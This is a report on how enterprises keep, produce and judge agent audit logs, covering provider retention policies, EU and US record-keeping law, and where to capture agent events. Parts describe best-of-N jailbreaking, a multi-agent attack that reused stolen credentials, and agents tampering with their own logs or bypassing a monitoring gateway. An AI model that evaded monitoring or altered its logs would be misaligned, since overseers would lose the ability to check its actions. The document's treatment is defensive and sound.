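# Customer-held audit logs for enterprise AI agents: keeping them, producing them on request, and judging how far to trust them

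## What customer-held agent logs are and how they came about

A customer-held agent log is a full record of what an AI agent did, which the company using the agent keeps in storage it controls. Companies now let agents read contracts, write software and move money with little supervision. An auditor or a public authority may later want to know what an agent did on a given day and on whose instructions, and would look in the log. Customer-held logs became a practical matter for many large firms in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that sell access to AI models, each announced a way for business customers to keep records that the sellers' safety checks rely on.

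### Terms and an example

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The provider is the company that runs the agent's underlying model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The customer is the enterprise that uses the agent, called the "deployer" in EU law. A session is one run of the agent on a task. An event is one logged step in a session: a prompt (the text sent to the model), a response from the model, or a tool call (an instruction to another program).

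A hypothetical bank uses an agent to review and release payments to suppliers. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order and compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file. If the numbers differ, it refers the case to a clerk; otherwise, it tells the payment system to pay. Each session produces about 30 events of 20 kilobytes each, and the bank runs 2,000 sessions a day. This adds up to 60,000 events and 1.2 gigabytes a day, or 36 gigabytes in a 30-day month. A month of records would fit on an ordinary memory stick, so their size is no reason for the bank to leave them with someone else.

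Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), describes it as a promise to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic grants ZDR customer by customer and reserves the right to store content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that check traffic for signs of harm. If those filters flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. ZDR does not cover some features. For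 example, a file that a customer uploads to Anthropic's file-storage service stays there until it expires or the customer deletes it.

ZDR limits only what the provider keeps. If the bank signed a ZDR contract and built no log of its own, nobody would have a record of what its agent read and wrote, apart from these exceptions.

Encryption gives customers another kind of control. An encryption key is a secret value that software needs to make encrypted data readable, so a company without the key can store a file but can't read it. With a customer-managed key, the customer creates the key in its own account with a cloud company and lets the provider use it. Anthropic offers such keys to eligible organisations, and the cloud company's audit log records every use Anthropic makes of them. The customer can withdraw the key. If it destroys the only copy, nobody can read the data again, including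 the customer.

### Auditors and regulators

An auditor examines a company's records and gives an opinion on them. The company engages and pays the auditor, or accepts one because a contract with a client or an insurer requires it. Even when the law requires a company to have its accounts audited, the company and the audit firm still enter into an engagement. Much of the auditor's leverage comes from being able to refuse a clean opinion if it does not get the records, which investors and lenders will notice.

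A regulator is a public authority whose powers come from statute. A banking supervisor, for example, can demand documents, send inspectors, impose fines and restrict a bank's licence, and the bank cannot replace it. When a company hands over records requested by an auditor, a regulator or a court, lawyers call this production.

Auditors and regulators may also use the same log to answer different questions. An auditor who samples last year's supplier payments usually has the finance department's help and wants to know whether the controls worked. A regulator may investigate because it already suspects the bank of wrongdoing, in which case the completeness of the log becomes part of the dispute.

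### Who can hold what

In the simplest arrangement, the provider keeps the records. For example, Anthropic stores session transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, until the customer deletes them. A customer can therefore have some control over records stored on the provider's servers.

A customer can instead keep all the logs itself. Under ZDR, the provider discards each prompt and response, while the customer's software writes every event to storage that the customer owns or rents. An auditor then needs to ask only the customer for records. The provider could confirm little of what they show, because it would have only usage and billing figures and whatever its safety filters had kept.

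Companies can also split custody, because storing records, holding the keys and analysing the content are separate jobs. The systems that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 both do this. Under Anthropic's, the customer can control the storage and the keys while automated software scans the records for misuse. OpenAI has described a variant in which it stores the content and the customer controls the keys. The bank's records would then be in OpenAI's data centres, but OpenAI's staff could not read them, and the bank could make them unreadable to everyone by destroying the key.

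### The 30-day rule and its reversal

By early 2026, large companies expected zero data retention (ZDR). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes it as the arrangement most regulated buyers wanted. They could get it whether they bought Claude models directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud.

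On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model; Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all prompts and responses on every platform that offered either model. The change affected only organisations with ZDR, since Anthropic already retained other customers' conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out the next day that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated.

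Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it retains data to detect attacks that show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. A filter that checks each version separately and keeps no record has little evidence of an attack, whereas the whole series is easy to recognise. Anthropic made the same argument about espionage and data extortion, where an attacker can divide the work into steps that each look innocent.

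Later evidence supports the general point. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September threat report, which documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case for 30 days in particular is weaker. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic argued for storing data over "a meaningful period of time" and never claimed that detection required exactly a month.

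Anthropic's staff could not read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they could not change recorded each access. Many regulated firms still could not use the models. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Lutkus (2026) warned people in those professions to consider the new terms before putting another sensitive document through Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models on June 12 for unrelated reasons and restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the retention rule still in force.

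The firms' objections were partly administrative. A company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, amend its contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and audit. According to Help Net Security, the firms accepted the idea of review but also objected to who would do it. Many work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they have trained and cleared their own staff for that work. The invented bank would have this problem even with invoices, because a law firm's bill can reveal a merger that the bank has not announced.

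Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic, in an August risk report, called its rule requiring data logs "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and said it could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. On August 19, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said it would begin rolling out in September. The system looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps either the content or the keys to it. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and in a later one asks which security tools can detect an intruder. The two companies agreed that single requests reveal too little but differed over who should hold the accumulated record.

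Anthropic changed course on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the company's own system for letting customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. Anthropic said it had worked with more than 100 customers on the design. Eight of the contributors belonged to the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Its president, Scott DePasquale, said they asked who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. Wells Fargo said of the outcome, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." This is good evidence of what large banks wanted from a provider. It is weaker evidence of what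 other firms want, since the feedback came from large buyers who chose to take part, and it doesn't show what an outside examiner would want from the banks.

Commercial pressure probably contributed to the decision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* discussed it in the context of Anthropic's dependence on business revenue and its upcoming stock-market listing. The article also noted that the June rule would still apply to subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

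The public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened on November 23. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still retain prompts and responses for 30 days, but can now keep them in their own cloud storage, under keys that they hold. Headlines such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore describe the transitional offer better than the final system. Customers who have neither the new system nor the transitional offer remain under the original rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under that rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on November 9.

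A 30-day store of prompts and responses is not a full audit log, because Anthropic chose what it contains and how long it is kept in order to catch misuse. An auditor who examines the bank's January payments in the autumn needs records that Anthropic's rule would have let the bank delete in February. The auditor also needs to see what the payment system did, as well as what the model wrote. The bank has to build that fuller log itself.

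### The company as keeper of its own evidence

Suppose the bank's agent pays several hundred forged invoices. The bank holds the log, which is the main evidence of what it had instructed the agent to check and whether any clerk saw a warning. The central difficulty with customer-held records is that the party whose conduct may be examined holds the evidence.

The June rule had unintentionally reduced the difficulty, because a second copy of the prompts and responses existed outside the customer's control for 30 days. It was a weak safeguard because the copy was temporary, nobody had designed it for auditors, and a provider has its own interest in how its model appears. Still, a bank that rewrote a conversation in its log during those 30 days ran some risk of contradiction. When the bank holds the only copy, that risk is gone unless another check replaces it.

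Four parties might damage the log. A single employee might delete the events that show a payment to a friend's company. An outside attacker with stolen credentials might erase the traces of a break-in. The agent itself might damage the log if its permissions give it access to the log's storage. Help Net Security lists agents that exploit software flaws to get into internal databases among the behaviour that Anthropic's monitoring should catch, and a log is such a database. The company as a whole might also damage the log, through a decision by the people in charge or a practice that they tolerate.

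Anthropic's September announcement mentions insider risk, stolen credentials and destructive agents, but it concerns misuse of models and does not consider the hardest of the four cases, in which the customer itself tampers with the records. The usual defences against an employee, an attacker or an agent divide power inside the company. For instance, a second person must approve a deletion, or the agent may add events to the log but not remove them. These defences work as long as somebody with authority wants the log intact. If the bank's management wants it gone, the same management appoints both approvers, sets the agent's permissions, controls the encryption key and decides what to hand over. It could shorten the retention period and describe the deletion as routine housekeeping. It could also stop logging one type of payment, which would leave no deletion for an examiner to find.

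## What the law requires companies to keep, delete and hand over

Companies can shorten a retention period or stop logging only where the law allows it, but they have considerable discretion over logs from AI agents. The EU AI Act expressly requires logs from some AI systems, but those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most other duties come from older rules on business records, computer security and personal data. Their drafters did not have agents in mind, so lawyers have to work out whether the rules cover an agent's log.

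### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which two annexes define. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act has no separate rules for agents, but an agent is an AI system, so the logging duties apply to high-risk agents.

Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the records must help to identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and help the developer to monitor it after release and the customer to monitor it in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act prescribes no format or particular fields for nearly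 all systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the customer to keep them too. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and defines it as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. One company can be both developer and customer. If the invented bank builds its payment agent on a Claude model, the bank is the agent's developer and Anthropic supplies the model. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) applies the same reasoning to in-house chatbots, where it says a firm takes on a provider's transparency duties if it puts its own brand on the chatbot, even if another company supplies the model.

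Developers and customers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control.

### Control over logs under zero data retention

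The Act does not define control. The bank clearly controls a log held in its own cloud account under its own key, and clearly does not control the copy that Anthropic keeps on its servers for 30 days. OpenAI's variant, in which OpenAI stores the content and the customer holds the key, is less clear. A regulator could reasonably treat those records as under the customer's control, provided the customer can download and decrypt them whenever it wants.

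Zero data retention (ZDR) is harder to deal with when the customer has built no log of its own, because nobody has a record to keep. Read literally, Article 26(6) then requires nothing of the customer, because it covers only existing logs that the customer controls. A company that wanted no records could sign a ZDR contract, leave its own logging off and claim to comply.

Other parts of the Act count against that reading. A customer must follow the system's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The customer must also monitor the system's operation, which is hard to do without records. These duties make it risky to leave logging off, but they don't expressly require the customer to record. No court has settled the point, since the high-risk duties do not apply yet. A cautious customer would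 assume that under a ZDR contract it must do all the logging itself.

### New dates, and which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The EU published this amending law in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed rather than tied to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not count on another extension.

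The Act does not apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date until the system's design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. This matters for agents because companies change them often. A bank might replace the underlying model twice a year and add a new tool every month. Disputes over whether a new model counts as a significant design change are likely to be common.

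The bank's payment agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers. If so, the logging articles would not cover it. A similar agent that assessed whether people could repay a loan would fall within Annex III. The Commission's draft guidelines treated human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, so having a clerk approve each decision would not by itself exempt the agent. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines when The Legal 500 published its article on November 20. Some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, but never if they profile people.

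Article 26(12) requires customers to cooperate with any action the authorities take over a high-risk system. Article 21 requires developers to give an authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request. Neither article sets a deadline in days. If a bank uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the authority will normally be the bank's financial supervisor. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, and may carry out inspections. National authorities got their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but Data Protection Report notes that enforcement in practice depends on whether each member state has set up its authority.

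### US brokers and SEC Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. It doesn't apply to banks themselves, but many large banks own a broker-dealer that must comply. The rule doesn't include AI logs in its list of business records, but it is interpreted to cover agent logs when something in the log is also one of the listed records.

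A broker-dealer must keep its ledgers and its daily record of cash receipts and payments for six years, and its bills payable and communications about its business for three. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17a–4* (2011) counts sales scripts as communications and also covers internal audit working papers, so the rule extends to documents that clients never see. For the first two years of either period, the broker-dealer must keep the records in an easily accessible place.

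Suppose the bank's agent also pays suppliers for the group's broker-dealer. The invoice it reads is a bill payable. The agent's instruction to the payment system supports an entry in the ledger, and an email to the supplier is a communication. Most of the 30 events in a session are harder to classify, such as a search for a purchase order or a passage in which the model compares two account numbers.

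A broker-dealer could argue that an agent's database search is not a communication under Rule 17a-4, and that it never had to keep a human clerk's thoughts about an invoice. But an agent's intermediate steps exist in writing, and instructions from one agent to another look much like an internal memorandum, which the rule does cover. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* recommends that firms record tool calls, data fetches and decision pathways and treat all of them as Rule 17a-4 records. This is a law firm's cautious advice, not a ruling. A broker-dealer that follows it keeps more than the rule clearly requires, but doesn't have to sort 30 events a session into those the rule covers and those it doesn't.

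The rule also governs how firms store electronic records. For many years they had to use write-once storage, which prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date. In 2022 the SEC amended the rule, and since January 2023 firms have been able to use an audit-trail system instead. This system may allow changes, but it must log every change and deletion with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. It must also keep enough information to re-create the original. If a clerk corrects a supplier's number, a write-once system adds a second record beside the first, while an audit-trail system can show the corrected record as long as it can also restore the old number and show who replaced it.

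Firms must produce records "promptly", but the rule doesn't set a deadline in hours or days. The SEC backs this duty by requiring a named person to sign an undertaking. Under the old rule, that person had to be an independent third party, who promised to give regulators the records if the firm failed to. According to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), the signer can now be either a third party or one of the firm's own executive officers. An officer who signs must be able to access the records, directly or through specialists. The SEC says the officer can appoint up to three, who must report to the officer directly or indirectly.

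The change has a practical justification, since a third party with standing access to a broker's archive gives an attacker one more way in. But it also removed an outsider, and the officer who has promised to produce the records is part of management, which is a problem if management wants to delay or withhold them. The officer signed the promise, though, and so has a personal reason to keep it.

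A company that stores a broker-dealer's records must also file an undertaking with the SEC. In the usual version, the company promises to let regulators examine the records and to give them copies. Cloud companies disliked this promise because they often cannot read what their customers store. The 2022 amendments added a version for cases where the broker-dealer can access its records without the cloud company's help. In this version, the cloud company confirms that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises not to impede the regulators' access. This version suits a customer-held log encrypted with a key the customer manages.

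Some of these rules may soon change, so a firm designing an archive now should plan for that. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC has put possible changes to broker-dealer recordkeeping on its agenda. Investment advisers have a separate rule, and Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* that the SEC told the White House it could soon propose a lighter one.

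### FINRA on agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

The AI chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, suggests that monitoring may include keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model a firm used and when. It warns that an agent's long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace, and that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it. It advises firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and how to track its actions and decisions.

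These are suggestions, and none includes a retention period. Greg Ruppert's follow-up on how member firms use agents, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, similarly told a conference audience in October 2026 that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

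FINRA's position does not excuse firms from keeping agent records. If an employee's email to a client is a record, so is the same email from an agent. Examiners can also readily draw questions from the oversight report, and a firm that cannot say what its agent did will struggle to show that it supervised the agent. The SEC's examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year also include whether firms' use of AI fits their existing compliance and supervisory duties, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*.

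### Health data and EU financial firms

HIPAA, the US law on health information, binds hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its security rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems containing electronic health information. This requirement covers agent logs by interpretation, because an agent that reads patient files is working in such a system. The rule sets no retention period for raw logs, but it requires organisations to keep documentation of required policies and activities for six years, and many apply that period to logs to be safe. The Department of Health and Human Services can ask for access to records during normal business hours, or at any time if it believes someone may hide or destroy them.

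The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It covers the reliability and security of their computer systems, and is interpreted as covering AI agents too. The technical standards under DORA require a firm to protect its logs against tampering and deletion, and to decide which events to log and how long to keep the logs, in proportion to the risk. The firm must therefore be able to justify the retention period it chooses.

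If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires its contract to give the financial firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank could use these rights to inspect how Anthropic or OpenAI runs its service, but not to recover conversations that the provider had discarded under ZDR. The bank has another reason to hold a log it can search at once, because DORA gives it four hours to send its first notification after classifying an incident as major.

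### Limits on keeping records

A company that kept every event forever would satisfy most of these rules but break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows companies to keep personal data only as long as the data's purpose requires. The GDPR is interpreted as covering agent logs that contain information about identifiable people. The bank's log is covered because it holds the names of suppliers' staff, the account numbers of self-employed tradespeople and the decisions of the bank's own clerks.

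*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, describes the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company that keeps the logs longer needs its own reason, such as a yearly audit or the time limit for bringing a claim. If the bank's payment agent is not high-risk, the bank cannot rely on this baseline and has to justify the retention period from the first day.

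People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse while it needs the data for a legal claim or to comply with a legal obligation, but only obligations under EU or member state law count. An EU bank that keeps a clerk's messages because of the US SEC's Rule 17a-4 therefore needs another justification under the GDPR. Setting too long a retention period is more serious with write-once storage, because a bank that locks its log for six years but can justify only two cannot delete the data when it should.

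The log also records how clerks work. It can show who handled each case that the agent referred, how long the case took and whether the clerk overruled the agent. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. National law can go further. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that courts must ask whether an employer gave staff advance notice of monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer that keeps an agent log for audits and later uses it to rank clerks would face both questions.

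Legal privilege limits what a company must hand over, but not what it may keep. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. If a bank's agent reads a law firm's bill that describes a planned merger, the bank may be able to withhold the description, but not the fact that it paid the bill, because privilege does not cover underlying facts.

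How far legal privilege protects a company's records depends on who asks for them. In competition investigations, the European Commission does not recognise privilege for communications with in-house lawyers. A US bank can give privileged documents to its federal banking supervisor and still refuse them to everyone else. A company that keeps legal advice and ordinary payment records in the same log will have to separate them each time before it hands records over, and the examiner has to trust it to do so honestly.

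### Legal holds and the order against OpenAI

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that may matter to a dispute or investigation. In the US, the duty to keep these records begins when a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. From then on, the hold overrides the company's deletion schedule and any contract in which it promised to delete the records. The hold covers only relevant records and does not normally require a company to start recording anything new. Penalties for ignoring a hold can be severe if the company meant to deprive the other side of evidence.

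The best-known example for AI logs is OpenAI's dispute with the *New York Times*. The newspaper had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for users. On May 13, 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Court Orders OpenAI to Retain All Output Log Data*, the order applied even where OpenAI had committed to deleting the data. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it also covered outputs to paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

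OpenAI argued in a June 3 brief in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified such a broad demand. The newspaper's side argued that once OpenAI had deleted a conversation, nobody could check whether it contained a copied article.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as affected by the order, along with API customers without a ZDR agreement. The judge clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. API customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and responses. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in reassuring its customers, but it fits the wording of the order, which covered only data that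 OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except for data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The order gives no reason for the exception, but all of these places have privacy laws like the GDPR. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were. Both sides remained bound by the ordinary federal rule on lost electronic evidence.

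For the bank, the case is a reason to want ZDR. A court can override a provider's promise to delete data, even in a lawsuit unrelated to the bank, but it cannot preserve data the provider never kept. A customer-held log brings back some of the risk. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the provider could reach logs on a customer's servers. In US litigation, a party must produce documents under its "control", and the person suing might argue that a provider whose software scans the logs has some control over them. That person could also subpoena the bank directly.

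A legal hold on the bank's log would usually arise from the bank's own affairs. Suppose a supplier complains in June that the agent sent a payment meant for it to a fraudster's account in March, and the supplier's lawyer threatens to sue. The bank must then stop deleting the sessions that concern that supplier and any others that may show the same fault. The bank would be wise to pause deletion of all sessions for a few days while it identifies them.

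### The rules applied to the bank

| Rule | Are agent logs covered? | Record | Period | Who may ask | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Expressly, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatically generated logs under the company's control | At least six months | National authorities, financial supervisors, the AI Office | No fixed number of days |
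| SEC Rule 17a-4 | By interpretation | Listed business records and communications of broker-dealers | Usually three or six years | SEC, FINRA, state securities regulators | "Promptly" |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Expressly, as suggestions only | Prompts, outputs, model versions, agent actions | None given | FINRA | No deadline of its own |
| HIPAA security rule | By interpretation | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | None for raw logs; six years for required documentation | Department of Health and Human Services | During normal business hours; at any time in urgent cases |
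| DORA | By interpretation | Security and operational logs of financial firms | Set by the firm according to risk | Financial supervisors | Set by the supervisor; four hours for the first notice of a major incident |
| GDPR | By interpretation, if the log contains personal data | Personal data | No longer than necessary | The person concerned; data protection authorities | One month for a person's request, with possible extensions |
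| US legal hold | By interpretation, if the log is relevant | Anything that may matter to the dispute | Until the hold ends | The opposing party, the court | Usually 30 days to answer a document request |

If the bank is in the EU, DORA and the GDPR apply to its payment agent today. Rule 17a-4 matters only for payments the agent makes on behalf of a US broker-dealer in the group. HIPAA does not apply, and the AI Act's logging articles probably never will unless the bank uses the agent for something else. Accounting and tax law require the bank to keep invoices and payment records, which are separate from the agent's log, for several years.

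Six months of complete logs would come to about 11 million events, or 220 gigabytes. Three years would take 1.3 terabytes and six years 2.6, which is still a small archive for a bank. The GDPR is therefore a stronger reason than storage for the bank to delete logs early.

Even so, six months would be too short for the bank's auditor. If the auditor arrives in October to examine payments from January, a six-month schedule will have deleted those sessions in July. Eighteen months of logs would take up about 660 gigabytes and cover a full financial year and the audit that follows it. The bank could give that audit as its reason under the GDPR for keeping the logs that long. None of the rules that apply to the agent today expressly requires the bank to record the model's prompts and responses. DORA requires the bank to log events but lets it decide which ones, so a bank that recorded only the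 final payment instruction might have little to delete or hand over.

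## Deciding what to record and where to capture it

The bank can record its agent's work at five points: the call to the model, the framework that runs the agent, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the identity system, and the payment system. None of them captures a whole session, and different teams in the bank control them.

### Five capture points

The call to the model is the easiest place to start. Developers add code to the program that sends prompts to the provider, and this code saves each prompt and response with the model's name. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database company Greptime, shows that this takes one line of code for programs that use OpenAI's Python library, although developers must turn on content recording separately. The bank then has a record of everything the model read and wrote, but not of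 what happened next, because a model that "calls a tool" only writes a request in a fixed format, which other software has to carry out. Anyone who can change the program's settings can also turn the recording off.

The agent framework is the program that sends the prompts, runs the tools the model asks for and passes the results back. Recording here captures retries, clerks' approvals, the use of tools that run on the same machine and handovers between agents. It can also capture changes to the agent's memory. When a session grows too long for the model, the framework may replace earlier messages with a summary, which may leave out a warning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore records each replacement and each return to an earlier state. The framework's record does not show what a remote system did with a request. The agent's developers control this record,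 and so does the agent if it can edit files or settings on the machine.

A gateway is a server that relays the agent's tool calls. It can record each call's full arguments and result, and it can refuse a call. The security team can run it on a separate machine so that the agent's developers can't switch it off. But it doesn't record the agent's planning, its use of local tools, or any call that takes another route, as Wang (2026) acknowledges in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for a company that sells gateways. The bank must therefore block every other network path from the agent to the payment system.

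The delay a gateway adds is too small to justify doing without one. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Blocking calls is harder than recording them. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the bank's agent made ten tool calls a session, that rate would produce 240 false alarms a day. The bank could instead have the gateway record everything and block only payments that break a fixed rule.

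The identity system issues the credentials the agent uses to log in to other systems. Its log shows which account received permission to release payments, when, and who granted it, but not what the account did with the permission. If three agents share an account, or an agent uses a clerk's login, a reader of the log can't tell them apart, so each agent needs its own account. The identity system's administrators control this log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, puts permissions and access scopes in a separate category from inputs and results.

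The payment system records the amount, the receiving account, the time and the login that ordered the payment. The finance department needs these records for the accounts anyway, and it runs the system, so the agent's developers have no control over them. The payment system has no record of invoices that the agent rejected, because no payment order reached it.

The bank must be able to match records from different capture points. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Greptime describes how the agent's software and the tool's server can each record the same call with nothing to link the two records. Sending a shared identifier with every call links them. If the bank's payment system is too old to accept an identifier, the gateway can save the payment reference that the system returns.

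### A minimum event record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its names for AI systems appear in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A span is the record of one operation, with a start and an end. The table below gives a minimum record of the bank's agent paying an invoice from an invented paper supplier, with the matching name where these documents have one.

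| Field | Entry for the payment | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Time | January 14, 2027, 10:42:07.318 to 10:42:07.902 UTC | Start and end of the span |
| Session and event | Session 0873, event 27 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the session |
| Agent and version | Supplier payments agent, version 3.2 | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 requested; the exact version that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
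| Who or what authorised the act | Payment rule 12, version 4, signed by the head of accounts payable: pay matching invoices up to €25,000 | None for tool calls |
| Input | Invoice 4471 (event 3), supplier's file (event 8), purchase order (event 11) | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Tool call with arguments | Release payment: €18,240, invoice 4471, full number of the receiving account | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
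| Result | Accepted, payment reference 559201 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Approval or refusal | Gateway allowed the call under rule 12; no clerk needed | None for tool calls |

The log needs two entries for the model, the name the customer requested and the version that answered, because the customer may use a general name that doesn't specify a dated version. If the agent starts making mistakes in March, the bank will want to know whether the model changed.

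The two rows without a standard name matter most to an auditor who asks whether a payment was allowed, and the bank can add its own fields for them. The example tool-call record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the version of the policy that permitted the call and a short code computed from the information behind the decision, so that someone can check that information later. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that an authorisation must cover the arguments of the call. If a clerk's approval refers only to "invoice 4471", the agent could change the account number afterwards and still appear to have permission. The approval should therefore include the amount and the account.

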